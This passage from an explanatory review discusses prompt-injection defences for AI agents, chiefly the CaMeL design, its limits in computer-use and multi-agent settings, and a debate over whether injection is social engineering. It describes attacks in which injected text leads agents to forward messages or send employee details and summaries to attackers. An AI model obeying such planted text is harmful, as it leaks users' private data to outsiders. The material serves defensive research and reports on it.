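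*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A user wants to send Bob a message about a meeting at 3pm, and Bob's address is in a chat channel. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program that reads the channel, has the other model find Bob's address, and sends the message. Ordinary software then runs the program.

If somebody posts an instruction in the channel to forward everyone's messages to an outsider, nothing happens, because the program contains no such step. The planning model never reads the instruction, so it makes no difference whether the text is in plain view, in white text or in invisible Unicode characters, or how much it sounds like the user.

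An attacker could still trick the second model into returning the wrong address for Bob. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a similar example for the basic two-model design, in which an injection makes the second model copy private notes into a reply that the program was going to send anyway. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the developer's policies and can refuse to send a message to an address that came from an untrusted source.

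Bob's real address came from the same channel as the attacker's, so a policy that blocks the attacker's address would also block Bob's, unless the user can confirm Bob's address or the agent can look it up in a trusted contact list. This kind of security requires someone to decide in advance which information may be used for what.

Some tasks are also hard to plan without seeing the page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the approach to agents that operate a computer's screen. It found that planning everything in advance was feasible, but the main limitation was tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds. If someone asks an agent to "follow the setup instructions on this site", the planning model can't plan the steps without reading the site.

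*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans are written in a form of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance how information will flow. Nikolaou and colleagues check some properties before the program runs, such as whether an agent that opens a security ticket will eventually close it.

CaMeL can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a second agent to fetch details of job applicants from a database, then asked a third to send a summary to a colleague named Julie. An injection in the database had no effect on the first two. But the coordinator included the database text in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user and sent the summary to the attacker as well as to Julie. trackr.live had warned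 of this kind of failure, in which a model trusts text because it comes from inside the system.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents send instructions and data separately. In their tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the extended version. Agents completed fewer tasks with the extended version, although the loss was modest for the strongest models. They ran these tests without CaMeL's policies, so the results show how well it protects the choice of actions, not the information passed to those actions.

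CaMeL also does not prevent a page from supplying false information. The false warning in Gemini's summaries could still work, because the program would display whatever summary the second model produced.

### Is prompt injection a form of social engineering?

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injection as a kind of social engineering aimed at conversational AI. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that early attacks could just state a command, but the most effective real-world attacks now rely on manipulation because models have become better at ignoring plain commands.

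In 2025, outside researchers reported an email attack that used only visible text. The email looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It listed a few ordinary tasks and claimed that the recipient's assistant was already authorised to send an employee's details to a checking service. In tests, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about new employees.

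OpenAI says that filters for malicious text usually miss such attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer limits the size of refunds because it expects some customers to deceive the worker. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard, which looks for attempts to send information from a conversation to an outside address. The safeguard either shows the user what the agent would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

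In December 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder, an AI news site, called the comparison with scams misleading.

The experiments with forged reasoning support this objection. The forgeries worked about as well when their justification was absurd, such as having a lucky coin, whereas a con artist needs a believable story. The models seem to have complied because the text resembled their own reasoning, which is a technical weakness more than gullibility.

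*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) makes a different comparison, to a buffer overflow. In this attack on ordinary software, a program stores an attacker's data in memory and the computer then runs it as code. Engineers made such attacks much harder by marking parts of memory as data that the processor must never run, and by adding other protections as attackers got around the first ones. On this view, developers should separate instructions from data inside the model, and should expect defences without that separation to keep failing.

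The comparison with memory is also imperfect, because a processor can refuse to run a block of data without losing anything, whereas a language model has to understand a web page to be useful. Whatever the model understands can influence what it does next. OpenAI's email worked partly because it gave false reasons for an action that fitted the user's request, and a human assistant might have believed them too. Limiting what a deceived agent can do makes sense under either comparison.
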